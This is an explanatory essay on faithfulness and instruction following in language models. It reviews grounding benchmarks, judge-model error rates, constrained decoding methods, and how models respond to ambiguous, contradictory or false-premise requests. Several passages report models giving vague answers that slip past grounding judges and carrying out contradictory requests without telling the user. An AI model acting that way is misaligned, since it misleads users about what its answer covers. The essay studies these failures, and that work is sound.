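Length explains part of this. Chatbot training makes answers longer, which leaves more room for unsupported claims, but faithfulness also fell substantially among answers no longer than the reference answer. Training on short answers makes replies to open-ended requests too brief, but the instruction score still fell by 22 per cent among replies whose length had hardly changed, compared with 37 per cent among all replies.

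These losses don't show that the two goals are incompatible. Every task with a supplied text came with an instruction not to add outside information, so a model that had become better at following instructions in general should have followed that one too. But Wu and colleagues had removed requests with supplied texts from the instruction data, so the model may have forgotten how to handle them.

Training on both kinds of task together supports this explanation. The table shows Vicuna's scores after different kinds of further training.

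| Further training | Faithfulness: summaries and full sentences | Faithfulness: short answers | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Supplied texts only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Both kinds mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Mixing the data removed most of the conflict, but Wu and colleagues thought the result still fell short and proposed a further step called RESET. The model trained on mixed data answers a sample of training requests several times each, with different levels of randomness in its word choice. Automatic judges score each answer on task performance and on either faithfulness or instruction following, depending on the request, with the second score counting double. The model then trains on the best answer to each request. RESET-S, the more successful version, used more answers per request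 and needed only 2,000 examples.

The gain from RESET is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues used the same automatic measure of faithfulness to choose the training answers and to grade the final model. No people rated the answers. The measure also favours copying. A short answer counts as faithful only if it appears word for word in the passage, so "Geese broke the glass" would score zero against the lighthouse leaflet, where other words separate "geese" from "broke". Vicuna's initial 0.10 therefore probably reflects answers in its own words more than invented ones. The measure for longer answers has a similar bias, because it compares single sentences. The model also improved on datasets kept out of training, so it had not just memorised the tasks, but it may have learned to copy more.

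### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark requires an answer to be both obedient and faithful to the source. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to rely only on that document. In one example, the document compares economic systems, and the user asks which famous economists it mentions. The answer must have headed sections with exactly three bullet points in each.

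A judge model checks whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and a single unsupported claim fails the answer. By itself, this rule would reward vague answers. Suppose a user supplies a company's annual report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The model being tested replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report fully supports this answer, but the answer doesn't identify any specific reasons. The judge therefore also checks whether the answer adequately addresses the request, and if it doesn't, the answer counts as wrong.

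In the original version, three judge models had to agree to disqualify an answer for not addressing the request. Disqualification lowered models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had the best score for grounding alone, lost the most and dropped to second place.

Vague answers may have been more common than the small effect suggests, because the judges missed most of them. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers that people had labelled. The error rates imply that about 150 of these answers were inadequate, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 37 per cent of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26 per cent and GPT-4o 19 per cent. An answer was rejected only if all three judges agreed, so together they could have caught at most 19 per cent. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding.

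*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept the same requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table shows some of the new scores as percentages.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
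| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini came last, and several reasoning models also did badly on Vectara's leaderboard. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which scored higher, also reason before answering. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.2 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

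A combined score can't show whether an answer failed because it was incomplete or because it contained an unsupported claim. A related test in the same suite, in which models answer questions about images, scores the two separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7 per cent of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8 per cent. GPT-5 covered the essential facts less often (59.9 per cent) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7 per cent). The share of answers that did both was similar, at 46.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.1 per cent for GPT-5.

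### How much do the judges' errors matter?

Cheng and colleagues checked the new judges on 320 answers that people had rated for grounding. Both had a macro-F1 of about 65. The judges' published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers accepted | 210 of 252 | 183 of 252 |
| Ungrounded answers rejected | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |

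Gemini missed more than half of the ungrounded answers, while GPT-5 caught more of them but wrongly rejected over a quarter of the grounded ones. Gemini was right 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5 72 per cent. A program that accepted every answer would have been right 79 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been only 44.

These errors also shrink the score differences between models. If both judges always made mistakes at these rates, a model whose share of grounded answers was 10 points higher would score only 3.6 points higher, and no model could score below 42 on grounding, even with no grounded answers. Both o3 and o4-mini scored lower. Disqualified answers may explain part of the shortfall, but the judges' error rates probably also vary from model to model.

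If so, a model can gain or lose several points because of how it writes. Suppose two models each give grounded answers 79 per cent of the time, but the judges wrongly reject 17 per cent of one model's grounded answers and 22 per cent of the other's. The scores would differ by about 4 points although the models were equally faithful. The published margins of about 2 points either way don't cover this kind of error. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are within a point of one another. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is uncertain, but the judges' errors alone are unlikely to explain the 38-point gap between it and o3.

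Google also has an interest in the results, because it built the benchmark and one of the two judges is a Google model. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) explains that Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, runs the tests and keeps about half of the requests private. In the original version, judges rated their own model's answers about 3 per cent higher on average than those of other models. Still, GPT-4o rated itself 5 to 10 points below Gemini 1.5 Flash, so favouritism did not determine the whole ranking.

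### Copying and rephrasing

The easiest way to be faithful to a source is to copy it. A copied sentence nearly always follows from its source, so the sentence-copying program that Rashkin and colleagues tested scored almost perfectly on attribution.

But a copied sentence often reads badly out of context. If a museum visitor asks why the lamp went dark, a program that can only copy sentences from the leaflet must answer with one that begins "In that time". The visitor can't tell what time this means, because the leaflet mentions Doyle's nineteen years in the sentence before. The program also can't tell a visitor that the lighthouse had been operating for about seventeen years when the lamp failed, because no sentence in the leaflet gives that figure.

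Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) tested a copy-only program in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Over 99 per cent of the program's extracts matched the supplied passage word for word. One of their fluency measures, MAUVE, compares a whole set of texts with a set of reference texts. On its scale of 0 to 100, the copy-only program averaged 10, while systems based on large language models averaged 53 to 77.

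MAUVE makes the program's writing look worse than it was, because it measures resemblance to the reference answers. Most of those were full sentences, while the program gave only extracts. For example, "August 2, 1955" would score badly as an answer to when the Space Race began, although most people would be happy with it.

Copying improves faithfulness so easily that a new method can seem to make a model more careful when it only makes the model copy more. Comparing the model with a copy-only program is useful, but comparing systems that copy the same amount is better. An evaluator can measure the share of three-word sequences in each summary that also appear in the source, then compare summaries with similar shares. Here is an invented example with 100 summaries from each system.

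| Summaries | System A: faithful | System B: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly copied | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Mostly rephrased | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All | 75% | 90% |

System B seems 15 points more faithful only because it copies more often. The two systems are equally faithful when both copy, and also when both rephrase. Wu and colleagues controlled for length but not for copying. In fact, they used the share of an answer's words and word pairs that appear in the passage as an extra measure of faithfulness.

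### Checking support word by word

A less restrictive approach lets the model use its own words but checks them as it writes. This is difficult because ordinary entailment checkers are designed for complete sentences, and a model chooses one token at a time. Earlier methods had the model draft the whole summary for every candidate token and checked that. This was slow, and an error later in the draft could count against a token that was fine.

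Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, instead trained a checker with about a billion parameters to judge unfinished text. They count a fragment as entailed if the source entails some sensible completion of it. For example, "The lamp went dark in 1891 after" passes because "geese broke the glass" could follow, but adding "gales" makes it fail because nothing in the leaflet supports gales.

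To make training examples, they took summaries in which GPT-4 had marked or planted an error and cut them off at different points. They labelled a fragment as entailed if it ended before the error and as not entailed if it included the whole error.

At each step, the language model proposes its likeliest next tokens, and the checker estimates the probability *p* that the source entails the text with each one added. If *p* is below 0.5, the method lowers that token's logit, the raw score ℓ that the model converts into a probability:

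$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + 5\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Tokens with higher values of *p* keep their original scores. Suppose the model gives "gales" a 60 per cent chance and "geese" 30 per cent, and the checker gives "gales" a *p* of 0.1. The odds of "gales" against "geese" then fall by a factor of 9⁵, or 59,049, so the model will almost certainly write "geese". If *p* were 0.45, the odds would fall only to about 37 per cent of their original value, and the model could still write "gales".

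Harary and colleagues tested this on Llama models summarising BBC articles. A separate checker measured the percentage of sentences that the article supported.

| Model size | Supported sentences | MAUVE | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.7 → 74.8 | 91.4 → 89.6 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.2 → 82.4 | 91.6 → 91.2 | 3.1 → 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5 → 87.0 | 91.3 → 91.3 | 5.3 → 7.2 |

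GPT-4.1 also rated the new summaries as more faithful. With the smallest model, the older method of drafting whole summaries took 114 seconds per summary and improved faithfulness about half as much.

The loss of fluency was tiny partly because Harary and colleagues chose a setting that made summaries as faithful as possible without lowering their scores on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE. When they let the checker adjust every token, including those it thought well supported, faithfulness on a sample of CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 80.7 to 87.9, but ROUGE-L fell from 16.9 to 16.0. They also saw the quality of the writing decline.

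The example summaries also suggest a change of style that MAUVE may not detect. In a report on a rowing regatta, the unassisted model wrongly placed Britain behind the Netherlands. The assisted model wrote "Romanians win, British eight hold off Netherlands challenge", which is right but reads like a headline and stays close to the article's wording. Harary and colleagues didn't measure copying, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from copying.

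Another of their examples is less successful. An article reports that a goalkeeper called Pidgeley, who had been playing for Leatherhead, could soon debut for Forest Green. The assisted summary still calls Pidgeley a "Leatherhead player" and turns 260 appearances into "over 260 league appearances". Harary and colleagues present this as a correction because the original summary had Pidgeley currently playing for Forest Green, although that description was arguably closer to the article.

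### Restricting quotations to the source

In some jobs, even an accurate paraphrase is unacceptable. Signé and colleagues, some of whom work for Airbus Protect, give the example of aircraft maintenance, where technicians must follow approved manuals exactly. Models can quote such manuals, but they often change the words inside the quotation marks.

Their method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), prevents this by changing which tokens the model may choose:

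1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket.
2. Inside the bracket, it may choose only a token that continues an exact passage from the source, or a closing bracket. Every other token has a probability of zero.
3. After the closing bracket, it writes freely again.

If a model using the lighthouse leaflet has written "The lamp went dark when [geese flew into the", it can only write "lantern" next or close the bracket. It can't write "gale" in a quotation, because the word isn't in the leaflet.

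The table compares CHyD with the same models when they wrote their quotations freely. The figures are averages over four sets of questions, and all but the times are on a scale of 0 to 100. "Exact evidence" is the percentage of cases in which the quoted words exactly matched the expected answer.

| Model | Quotations found in the source | Exact evidence | MAUVE | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
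| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 84.0 → 100.0 | 20.1 → 21.4 | 68.1 → 67.8 | 1.3 → 2.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9 → 98.5 | 24.1 → 28.4 | 67.8 → 76.6 | 1.6 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 87.1 → 100.0 | 32.8 → 32.6 | 61.0 → 58.9 | 1.3 → 2.9 |

The few remaining misquotations seem to occur when a model produces the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which doesn't trigger the restriction.

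Mistral-Nemo's higher MAUVE score comes mainly from a set of multiple-choice medical questions. On medical questions that required a free-form answer, all three models scored slightly lower on every measure of fluency and took 6 to 7 seconds per answer instead of about 2. So the restriction reduces fluency and speed most when the answer requires rephrasing. No human evaluators judged how the answers read.

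The guarantee covers only the words in brackets. Outside the brackets, a model can still write that a gale broke the glass. It can also give "[Ann Doyle]" as the cause, which is an exact quotation but the wrong answer. NEST, an older method that copies text mainly to save time, also produced exact quotations that didn't answer the question. When the correct number of aircraft was 117, it answered "1[1]", quoting only the second digit. With Qwen3, 99 per cent of NEST's quotations were in the source, but only 5 per cent exactly matched the expected answer.

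### Which conflicts are inherent?

For most requests, one answer can be fluent, obedient and faithful to the source. "Geese flew into the lantern in 1891 and broke the glass" is all three. When a model gives up one of these qualities for another on such a request, the cause is more likely its training than the task. When Wu and colleagues mixed the training data, the losses they had found mostly disappeared. Preference training may also make models more assertive without making them more faithful, but developers can change what it rewards.

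Scoring can also make a conflict look worse than it is. When Harary and colleagues' summaries of BBC articles became more faithful, their ROUGE-L scores fell slightly, probably because ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that repeat the journalists' own additions. A measure that counts only exact extracts as faithful wrongly penalizes good rephrasing.

Fluency and fidelity still conflict when the exact wording matters. If a technician needs the text of an approved procedure, the wording is part of the task, and a smoother version is less faithful even if it means the same thing. Better models won't change this, though they can write better sentences around the quoted procedure.

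Completeness also conflicts with safety for any model that makes mistakes, because each extra claim makes an answer more informative but riskier, especially under all-or-nothing scoring. Training a model on grounding alone would therefore teach it to say as little as possible. Requiring answers to address the request removes that incentive only if the judge can recognise a vague answer, and the original FACTS judges usually couldn't.

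## What is a faithful answer when the request or the source is defective?

A judge can reject an answer as vague only if the request made clear what the user wanted, and many requests don't. People leave things out, set conditions that can't all be met, assume things that are false, and supply documents that contain mistakes. A model can then follow the words literally, infer what the user meant, ask for clarification, answer while pointing out the problem, or decline. Which of these is faithful depends partly on what the request conveys beyond its words.

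### Explicit and implied requirements

The words of a request state its explicit requirements. An implied requirement is one a reasonable reader would infer from the words and the situation. If the museum visitor asks, "Can you tell me why the lamp went dark?", "Yes" answers the literal question, but the visitor obviously wants the reason.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how listeners work out what a speaker means but doesn't say. People normally assume that a speaker is cooperating. For Grice, this means giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more, not saying what one believes to be false or lacks evidence for, being relevant, and being clear. If a remark taken literally would break one of these maxims, the listener looks for a meaning that wouldn't. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions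 a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver concludes that it is probably open. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature.

Requests also carry implicatures. A visitor who asks in English for one sentence presumably wants an English sentence of ordinary length, because someone who wanted Welsh or a 200-word sentence would have said so. A rough test for telling an implicature from an explicit requirement is that a speaker can cancel only the implicature without contradiction ("one sentence, as long as you like"). A wish that the request doesn't convey is neither, so if the visitor secretly hopes to learn the species of goose, an answer that leaves it out is still faithful.

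Grice's account helps much less when the user has nothing definite in mind. Someone new to a subject may not know which details matter until they have read a first answer. If a user sets two incompatible conditions, the maxims suggest that something has gone wrong but not which condition to drop. Implicatures also depend on shared knowledge, and a model often lacks information about who is asking or why.

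### Literal wording or the user's purpose?

The case for judging answers by the literal wording of the request is that evaluators can check whether an answer follows it and users can predict the result. A program can count the sentences in an answer, but it can't determine what the user hoped for. Users who want something unusual, such as a letter full of deliberate spelling mistakes, can get it by asking.

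However, people can't write down everything they want. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for developers, who write one prompt for many users. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and they measured how often three models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, met the other ten anyway.

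In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The figure was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, but 22.9 per cent for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Updates could also change what a model did by default. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce it than the May version. But stating every requirement makes a prompt longer, and accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19 per cent as prompts grew.

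The argument for judging answers by the user's purpose is that following a request literally can defeat that purpose. For example, if a factory manager asks for a safety notice of under 50 words, a model could meet the limit by leaving out the warning, which would make the notice useless.

The usual reply is that a model can be wrong about the purpose, and that a loose standard would excuse almost anything. A model might decide that the visitor would want the lighthouse keeper to get some credit, and name Ann Doyle despite being told not to. Purposes are also harder to check, though not impossible. Yang and colleagues wrote programs and judge prompts to check their requirements, and the judge's verdicts agreed with people's 95.6 per cent of the time. But they kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important, so evaluators may agree on whether an answer mentions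 the weather and still disagree on whether it had to.

The better arguments for following a request's wording and for following its purpose are compatible. A model should follow clear, explicit conditions and use the purpose to fill gaps and interpret unclear words. If a clear condition seems to defeat the purpose, the model can comply and mention the problem, or ask first when a mistake would have serious consequences. Evaluators can still check the stated conditions with a program.

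### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and neither company asks its models to take instructions strictly literally. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, says that when instructions conflict, a model should prioritize the "letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking ones. A model that acts on a user's behalf should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects.

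The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers clarifying questions. In one of its examples, a user asks a model to "clean up my desktop". The user can easily undo moving files into folders, but perhaps not deleting them, so the model needs to be more certain of what "clean up" meant before it deletes anything. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

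*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's models to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules because it thinks rules can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. It accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps some for especially dangerous behaviour. These arguments about a developer's instructions are much the same as those about taking a user's wording literally.

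The two companies therefore differ more in method than in aim. OpenAI relies more on ranked instructions and specific rules, while Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's document, accepts that models have to follow the spirit of their instructions, but doubts that "do what I mean" will resolve conflicts between rules as models become more capable. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way.

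### The request leaves something unsaid

Suppose a user asks, "Who played Annie?" There were film versions in 1982, 1999 and 2014, each with a different actress, and naming any one of them would answer the literal question. If the user has just been discussing the 2014 film, the model can infer that they mean Quvenzhané Wallis. Otherwise the best reply is probably to name all three, since declining to answer wouldn't help the user and asking which film they mean would take more of their time.

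Asking a question, like checking an answer, makes more sense when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of writing the wrong report, which would waste 30 minutes of the user's time. If a question would prevent this 90 per cent of the time, asking saves about eight minutes on average, so a question that takes one minute to answer is well worth asking.

Models have tended to ask for clarification too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models answered directly more than 95 per cent of the time in most conditions. Even Claude models, which asked most often, sought clarification on at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and on fewer when they had supporting passages. Yet when asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent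 of the ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. This is partly true, but most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so the paper's results overstate how well they could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

More recent models ask more often, but not always about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, while no other model exceeded 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already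 stated.

Even when models asked about an omitted requirement on these tasks, they eventually met it in only 10 of 33 cases. At that rate, asking about the report would save less than three minutes instead of eight. In one typical failure, the model asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024. A model that had looked at the website before asking could have offered the user the right choice.

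Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They collected 203 pairs of queries from three junior researchers, each pair a first attempt and a final version. In 176 pairs, the final version contained information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question (45 per cent) or a precise technical term (37 per cent). Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing benchmark queries and scored the agents' answers against the original queries. The table shows the results, in per cent, for one benchmark, ResearchQA, when they removed every such detail.

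| Agent | Score, complete query | Score, details removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 21.5 | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 33.4 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

One query asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the query left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 83 to 42 per cent. When such details were left out on two other benchmarks, the share of cited documents that supported their claims hardly changed for DR Tulu (50.5 to 50.9 per cent) and fell slightly for GPT-5.4 (70.9 to 68.8 per cent), a difference that could be chance. An evaluator who checked only whether the sources supported the answers would have missed the problem.

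But some of the low scores went to faithful answers. A general query about tranexamic acid is reasonable, and a general answer is faithful to it. The scores measure how well the answers met the original query, which the agents often had no way of knowing. An agent that asked a clarifying question instead of writing a report would presumably score badly too, although asking may have been the best response.

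Running a model several times and comparing the results often fails to reveal that a request is missing a detail, at least when the request is for code. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that on 50 to 73 per cent of the underspecified tasks in one set, depending on the model, ten attempts produced programs that all behaved in the same way. The programs all reflected one reading of the task, so comparing them gave no sign that other readings were possible.

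If the missing item is the source itself, as with the articles that FAITHQA's authors removed, no inference can replace it.

### The conditions cannot all be met

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an email to a software developer. The email must contain exactly five sentences, but a later line requires at least ten. It must also open with both "I hope this message finds you well" and an apology.

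A model cannot follow every condition literally here. It might assume, as a human assistant might, that the later conditions reflect a change of mind and follow those, but a user who had pasted together two sets of instructions would not have intended that. Asking the user is safe and takes little effort. Writing one version and explaining which conditions it leaves out also works well, because the user gets a draft immediately and can still correct the choice. Choosing silently is the worst practical option, since the user may send the email without noticing.

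He and colleagues built 100 requests, each with several conditions, and added contradictory ones. They first asked models whether each request contained a conflict. Averaged over nine kinds of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 87.3 and GPT-4o 84.9. About half the requests contained a conflict, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 66. The models did much better than that, but the paper's figure of 49.4 for random guessing makes their advantage look larger.

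When asked to carry out requests with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in 36 per cent of cases, and in another 9 per cent resolved the conflict itself and told the user.

These conflicts were unusually clear because annotators revised any that were debatable, such as a limit of 150 to 200 words combined with an instruction to keep the email brief. Models would probably miss more of the debatable conflicts, though some of those would be harmless.

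Ordinary automated scoring discourages the best response to a contradictory request. Suppose a user asks for an email and sets two contradictory length conditions, one of which is five sentences. If a program counts the sentences in the reply, a clarifying question fails the five-sentence condition just as a bad email does, while a five-sentence email that ignores the contradiction passes one of the two conditions. Evaluators therefore have to remove contradictory requests from such a test or score them separately.

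### The request rests on a false premise

Suppose the museum visitor asks, "According to this leaflet, in what year did the gale break the lantern glass?" The literal answer, "1891", gives the right year but leaves the visitor believing that a gale broke the glass. "The leaflet does not mention a gale" is correct but omits the year. A better answer is "The glass broke in 1891, but the leaflet says geese broke it, not a gale." The visitor's purpose is clear enough that a clarifying question would only waste time.

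Some evaluations count a reply as an abstention even if it corrects a false premise and then answers the corrected question. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs its judge to do this. So a high abstention rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model often refuses to help.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include both answerable questions and questions that a model should not answer as they stand. Questions of the second kind have false premises, lack necessary information, have several readings, ask for opinions, depend on facts that have changed, or have no known answer (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026). Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average.

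Reasoning seems to help in another test. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures how accurately models respond to questions about false claims, worded to presuppose the claim more and more strongly. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Weakest presupposition, no reasoning | Weakest, with reasoning | Strongest, no reasoning | Strongest, with reasoning |
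|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 | 78.8 | 15.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2 | 78.9 | 46.5 | 52.9 |

Both results could be right, because the researchers here switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of training. Reasoning can help a model detect a false claim, while training that rewards final answers makes it less likely to stop without one. The user's wording has a much larger effect in the table, where models are far less likely to tell users that a claim is false if they treat it as settled.

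*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that models answer questions with false premises just as fluently as sound ones, so a fluent answer doesn't warn the reader that the question was defective. The study uses questions posted on Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. Asking the models directly whether a question's assumptions were sound helped only a little. Four of the five models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and the fifth did worse than chance.

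A premise can also be unsupported without being false. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added made-up premises to school mathematics problems. One problem gave no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price appeared only in the question.

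Madiraju tested four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters on 150 items of each kind. With the usable premises, the models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out that the problem lacked the necessary information. Madiraju accepts that $42 is a reasonable answer to "if the price is $3, what is the total?" Accepting what a speaker takes for granted is normally cooperative, as the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979. But accepting a premise is risky when it comes from a web page or another program, which has no authority over what the model should assume. In those cases, the model can answer $42 and add that this depends on a price the problem doesn't contain.

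Telling a model to check every premise can make it less accurate on answerable questions. Madiraju had one small model label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8 to 39.2 per cent. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly reports that checking presuppositions poorly lowers accuracy on ordinary questions.

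Models sometimes fail to object to a defective question even when they detect the defect. For example, they often give a value for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports a pattern in models' internal activity that separated impossible mathematics and coding questions from answerable ones before the model began its reply. This pattern was almost unrelated to the one behind refusals of harmful requests. Strengthening the impossible-question pattern made models object to such questions more often, and weakening it made them object less often, so developers may be able to train models to make better use of it.

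### The source contains an error

An answer that repeats a source's misprint is faithful to the source, and FaithEval rewards models for answering according to its false passages. People who rely on summaries may want more than faithfulness. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists who reviewed medical summaries thought it important not to repeat a source's errors. A model can usually meet both demands by reporting what the source claims and labelling any correction as its own.

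Some errors are visible without outside knowledge because the source contradicts itself. Companies often repeat a figure in several places. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) shows the number 49,120 in three tables of the 2024 annual report of BHP, a mining company, and explains that simple mistakes in preparing a document can make such figures disagree.

Here is an invented case. The museum at Carrow Point asks a model for a 100-word summary of its annual report, to send to the trustees. The report opens by announcing that 9,600 people visited in 2025, 20 per cent more than the 8,000 who came in 2024. Further on, it has this table of all visitors by season:

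| Season | Visitors in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spring | 1,240 |
| Summer | 3,610 |
| Autumn | 1,580 |
| Winter | 470 |

The rows add up to 6,900, which would be a fall of about 14 per cent from 2024. The report gives a rise of 20 per cent and uses it to justify opening on Mondays.

The report doesn't show whether 6,900 or 9,600 is right. The total of 9,600 is exactly 20 per cent more than 8,000, so it agrees with the growth figure. The table might have left out school parties, for example. Or someone might have swapped the first two digits of 6,900 when typing the total, and then calculated the growth from the mistyped total.

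| Response | What the trustees would get | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Comply literally | 9,600 visitors, up 20 per cent | No warning that the table disagrees |
| Infer a correction | 6,900 visitors, down 14 per cent | May replace a correct total with a wrong one |
| Leave out the total | Only the seasonal figures | Hides the report's main finding and the error |
| Ask first | Nothing until the museum replies | Delay, though the museum may know the answer |
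| Comply and flag | Both figures and a warning | Uses some of the 100 words |
| Decline | Nothing | The rest of the report is easy to summarise |

Complying and flagging is the best response unless the museum is available to answer straight away. The wording could be:

> In 2025 the Carrow Point museum reported 9,600 visitors, 20 per cent more than in 2024. But its seasonal figures add up to only 6,900, which would be a fall of about 14 per cent, so the total needs checking. Summer was the busiest season, with 3,610 visitors, and winter the quietest, with 470. An exhibition about shipwrecks opened in June. Roof repairs closed the tower for three weeks in October. The trustees cite the reported rise in visitors as the reason for their plan to open the museum on Mondays from April 2026, at an estimated cost of £14,000 a year for extra staff.

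This summary has exactly 100 words, so it meets the length condition whether "100-word" means exactly 100 or at most 100. The warning takes up 24 of them. The model could instead put the warning in a note below the summary, which would suit a museum that wanted to check the figures before sending it out. But a program that counted the whole reply would then mark it as too long, and someone might forward the summary without the note.

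Grice's maxims explain why the warning belongs there even though nobody asked for it. The trustees will assume that a cooperative summary includes anything they obviously need. If the model has found the mismatch and gives 9,600 without comment, they will reasonably conclude that the figure is sound.

The usual tests of faithfulness don't work well on this summary. An entailment test assumes a reader who accepts the whole report, which is impossible here because the total contradicts the table. The "according to" test works better, because an evaluator can check that the report's opening gives 9,600 and that the rows of its table add up to 6,900. A strict detector might still mark the advice to check the total as a hallucination, because that advice comes from the model rather than the report.

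The benchmark *FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can detect such errors in companies' financial statements, some of which contain planted numerical errors. It also asks models to find the lines that disagree. Locating the error matters for the museum too, because a warning that "some figures may be inaccurate" would not help the trustees decide about Mondays.
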